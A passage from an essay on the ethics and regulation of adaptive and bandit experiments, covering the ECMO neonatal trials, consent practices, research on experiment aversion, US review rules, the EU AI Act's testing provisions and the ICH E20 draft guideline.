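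In a comment printed with Ware's paper, Berry, the advocate of bandit trials, argued that the trial should not have randomised anyone because the Michigan results and historical death rates together were already ample evidence. ECMO was better in the Harvard trial, as Berry said. But 60% of the infants on conventional treatment survived, compared with the 20% that the researchers had assumed from past records, so those records were a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Berry replied that the Michigan infants had generally been sicker.

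Ware calculates that an ordinary trial with the same assumptions would have needed about ten infants per group. The play-the-winner rule limited conventional treatment to one infant in the Michigan trial, but ten more received it at Harvard, so the two trials together gave it to at least as many infants as a single ordinary trial would have. A bandit that minimises harm among its own participants can therefore shift risk to participants in the next study. However, nobody can know whether doctors would have accepted the result of an ordinary trial in 1985.

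A later British trial was much larger. Elbourne et al. (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, combined all four randomised trials and found that ECMO reduced the risk of death by 56%, with a margin of uncertainty from 39% to 69%. The Michigan team had been right about the treatment, but the dispute damaged their method's reputation. Robertson and colleagues report that trials rarely used response-adaptive randomisation for the next 20 years. One exception, a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn rule but started with a period that prevented large imbalances between the groups.

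### Consent after the draw

In both ECMO trials, investigators asked parents for consent only if their child had been assigned to ECMO. They did not ask the parents of infants on conventional treatment, because those infants were receiving what the hospital would have given them anyway. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught families a confusing choice and the guilt of having chosen wrong if the child died.

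The argument is humane, and ethics boards approved both trials, but parents did not learn that a random draw had kept their child from a treatment the doctors expected to be better. Ware acknowledges that withholding this information "raises some difficult questions". Similarly, users of most online services may receive the ordinary version without knowing that an algorithm could have chosen another.

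### The case for experimenting

Not experimenting can also harm people. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer describes an employer who wants staff to save more for retirement and thinks a letter telling them what colleagues of the same age save might help. The employer could send the letter to everyone on a hunch and never find out whether it worked, or send it to a random half of the staff and compare the results. Meyer argues that if it would be acceptable to send the letter to everyone or to no one, it can't be worse to decide at random who gets it. She calls the contrary intuition the "A/B illusion".

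In the message app, testing type E on 149 people would cause about 12 adverse reactions, compared with about 11,200 if the operators adopted it for everyone without testing it first.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director uses either posters or badges to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. People often approved of applying either policy to everyone but disapproved of an experiment that compared the two.

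Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. If 5% of people object to policy A and a different 5% object to policy B, 10% have a reason to object to an experiment that includes both. In seven of the nine scenarios, the researchers compared ratings of the experiment with ratings of whichever policy each person would have liked less. The averages were almost the same, 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less-liked policy. The researchers think the other two scenarios, including the one about the hospital director, introduced extra reasons to object.

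Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) maintain in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* that some people object to an experiment even though they approve of both options it compares. Another team later reproduced the original effect but concluded from six modified versions that it isn't robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) dispute that conclusion in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*. Meyer's ethical argument can be right either way, because it concerns what is acceptable rather than how many people accept it.

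### When this defence covers a bandit

Meyer's argument assumes that either of two options would be acceptable to give to everyone, so it supports a bandit that chooses among approved reminders, as Oralytics did. It doesn't justify trying a dose or message that nobody would have been willing to give to everyone, because the operators could leave that action out.

She also limits her defence to low-risk experiments that study a practice's effects on the people subject to it, and she excludes experiments meant to extract money from users. Her defence may or may not cover a bandit rewarded for engagement. In her handbook chapter, Meyer treats time spent on Facebook as a reasonable but imperfect sign that users enjoy it. She points out that people can want something now, such as a second helping of dessert, and also wish they didn't want it. Type E could be engaging in this way.

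According to the chapter, random assignment becomes unfair when there is good evidence beforehand that one option has a significantly worse balance of risk and benefit. In an ordinary test, a review board can check this once, before the start. A bandit gathers evidence while it runs, so an option that was acceptable at the start may become indefensible later. If the system doesn't record harm, nobody will know that this has happened. Random assignment remains defensible over time only if the operators measure harm and have decided in advance what result would make them remove an option.

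Meyer favours having a group that includes outsiders review an experiment, and telling subjects about it afterwards. Both suit experiments that have a plan and an end. A bandit that runs indefinitely has no obvious point for either, so its operators would have to schedule them, for example by submitting a report on harm to a review board every three months.

### Which experiments need ethics review

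US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that tests messages to improve its own app is doing quality improvement, which the chapter places outside this definition. The rules also apply mainly to federally funded research, although many universities extend them to all their studies. Makers of drugs and medical devices can avoid review much less easily, because the Food and Drug Administration regulates their trials regardless of who funds them.

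As a result, the same experiment may or may not need review, depending on who runs it and why. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that no meaningful difference between the activities justifies this. This inconsistency also lets academics avoid review by working with a company that runs the experiment for them. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* agrees with the usual defence that most online tests carry minimal risk, but notes that social media users get no protection as research subjects and are rarely even aware of the tests.

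An ethics board may also assess the wrong risk. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment that used Meta's testing system to test different advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination on people in six countries. A university ethics board ruled the study exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent, because they saw only aggregate statistics. That is a good reason to think the study protected people's privacy, but it doesn't address whether an advertisement could upset someone or put them off a vaccine.

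Where the US rules apply, a review board can waive consent if a study poses no more than *minimal risk*, meaning roughly the risks of daily life, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. The rules also require researchers to minimise risks and, where appropriate, to monitor the data for safety, but they don't set a limit on how often an algorithm may choose a harmful action.

### The EU AI Act

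Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on how a system is used rather than on whether its operator calls the work research. Most apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and some AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. An app that encourages walking would probably not be high-risk.

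Article 60 covers tests of the listed high-risk systems on real people before launch. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority and get its approval. In many cases, approval counts as given if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent, except for some law enforcement tests, and participants can withdraw at any time.

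The condition that decisions be reversible resembles Turchetta and colleagues' requirement of a safe way back, and it would rule out some actions. But these articles deal with testing before launch. A bandit keeps exploring after launch, when the Act no longer requires consent to each experiment.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. One example is how abandonment distorts the message app's data. Article 9 also requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A confidence bound on the rate of harm could serve as such a threshold, but the developer chooses the number.

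Articles 9 and 15 do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The articles on real-world testing are in a separate chapter, which the original Act scheduled to start applying on 2 August 2026.

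One part of the Act already applies to ordinary apps. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover an extreme version of type E, though an upsetting but honest message would probably remain legal.

### Rules for adaptive clinical trials

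Under EU law, trials of medicines need ethics review and, with narrow exceptions such as emergencies, informed consent. The expected benefits must justify the foreseeable risks, and the people running the trial must keep checking that they do. This continuing duty suits an adaptive algorithm better than a single approval at the start.

The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, published a draft guideline on adaptive trials, called E20, in June 2025. It was still a draft when the European and American consultations closed around the end of that year. E20 focuses on trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, and it covers changes to the share of participants who receive each treatment. It deals mainly with planning every adaptation in advance, limiting the chance of a false conclusion, estimating effects reliably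 and keeping interim results from influencing the people who run the trial. These measures would have addressed much of the criticism of the Michigan trial. Such guidelines are recommendations even when final, and E20 sets no maximum number of patients who may receive a harmful treatment.

These rules require review, consent, monitoring and a judgement that the risk is acceptable. None requires a per-round guarantee or a numerical cap on unsafe actions, so the people responsible for each study decide how to turn that judgement into a number. At Harvard, the researchers set the limit of four deaths themselves. They also considered three and five, and calculated that they would have a 55% chance of detecting the benefit they expected with a limit of three, 77% with four and 84% with five.
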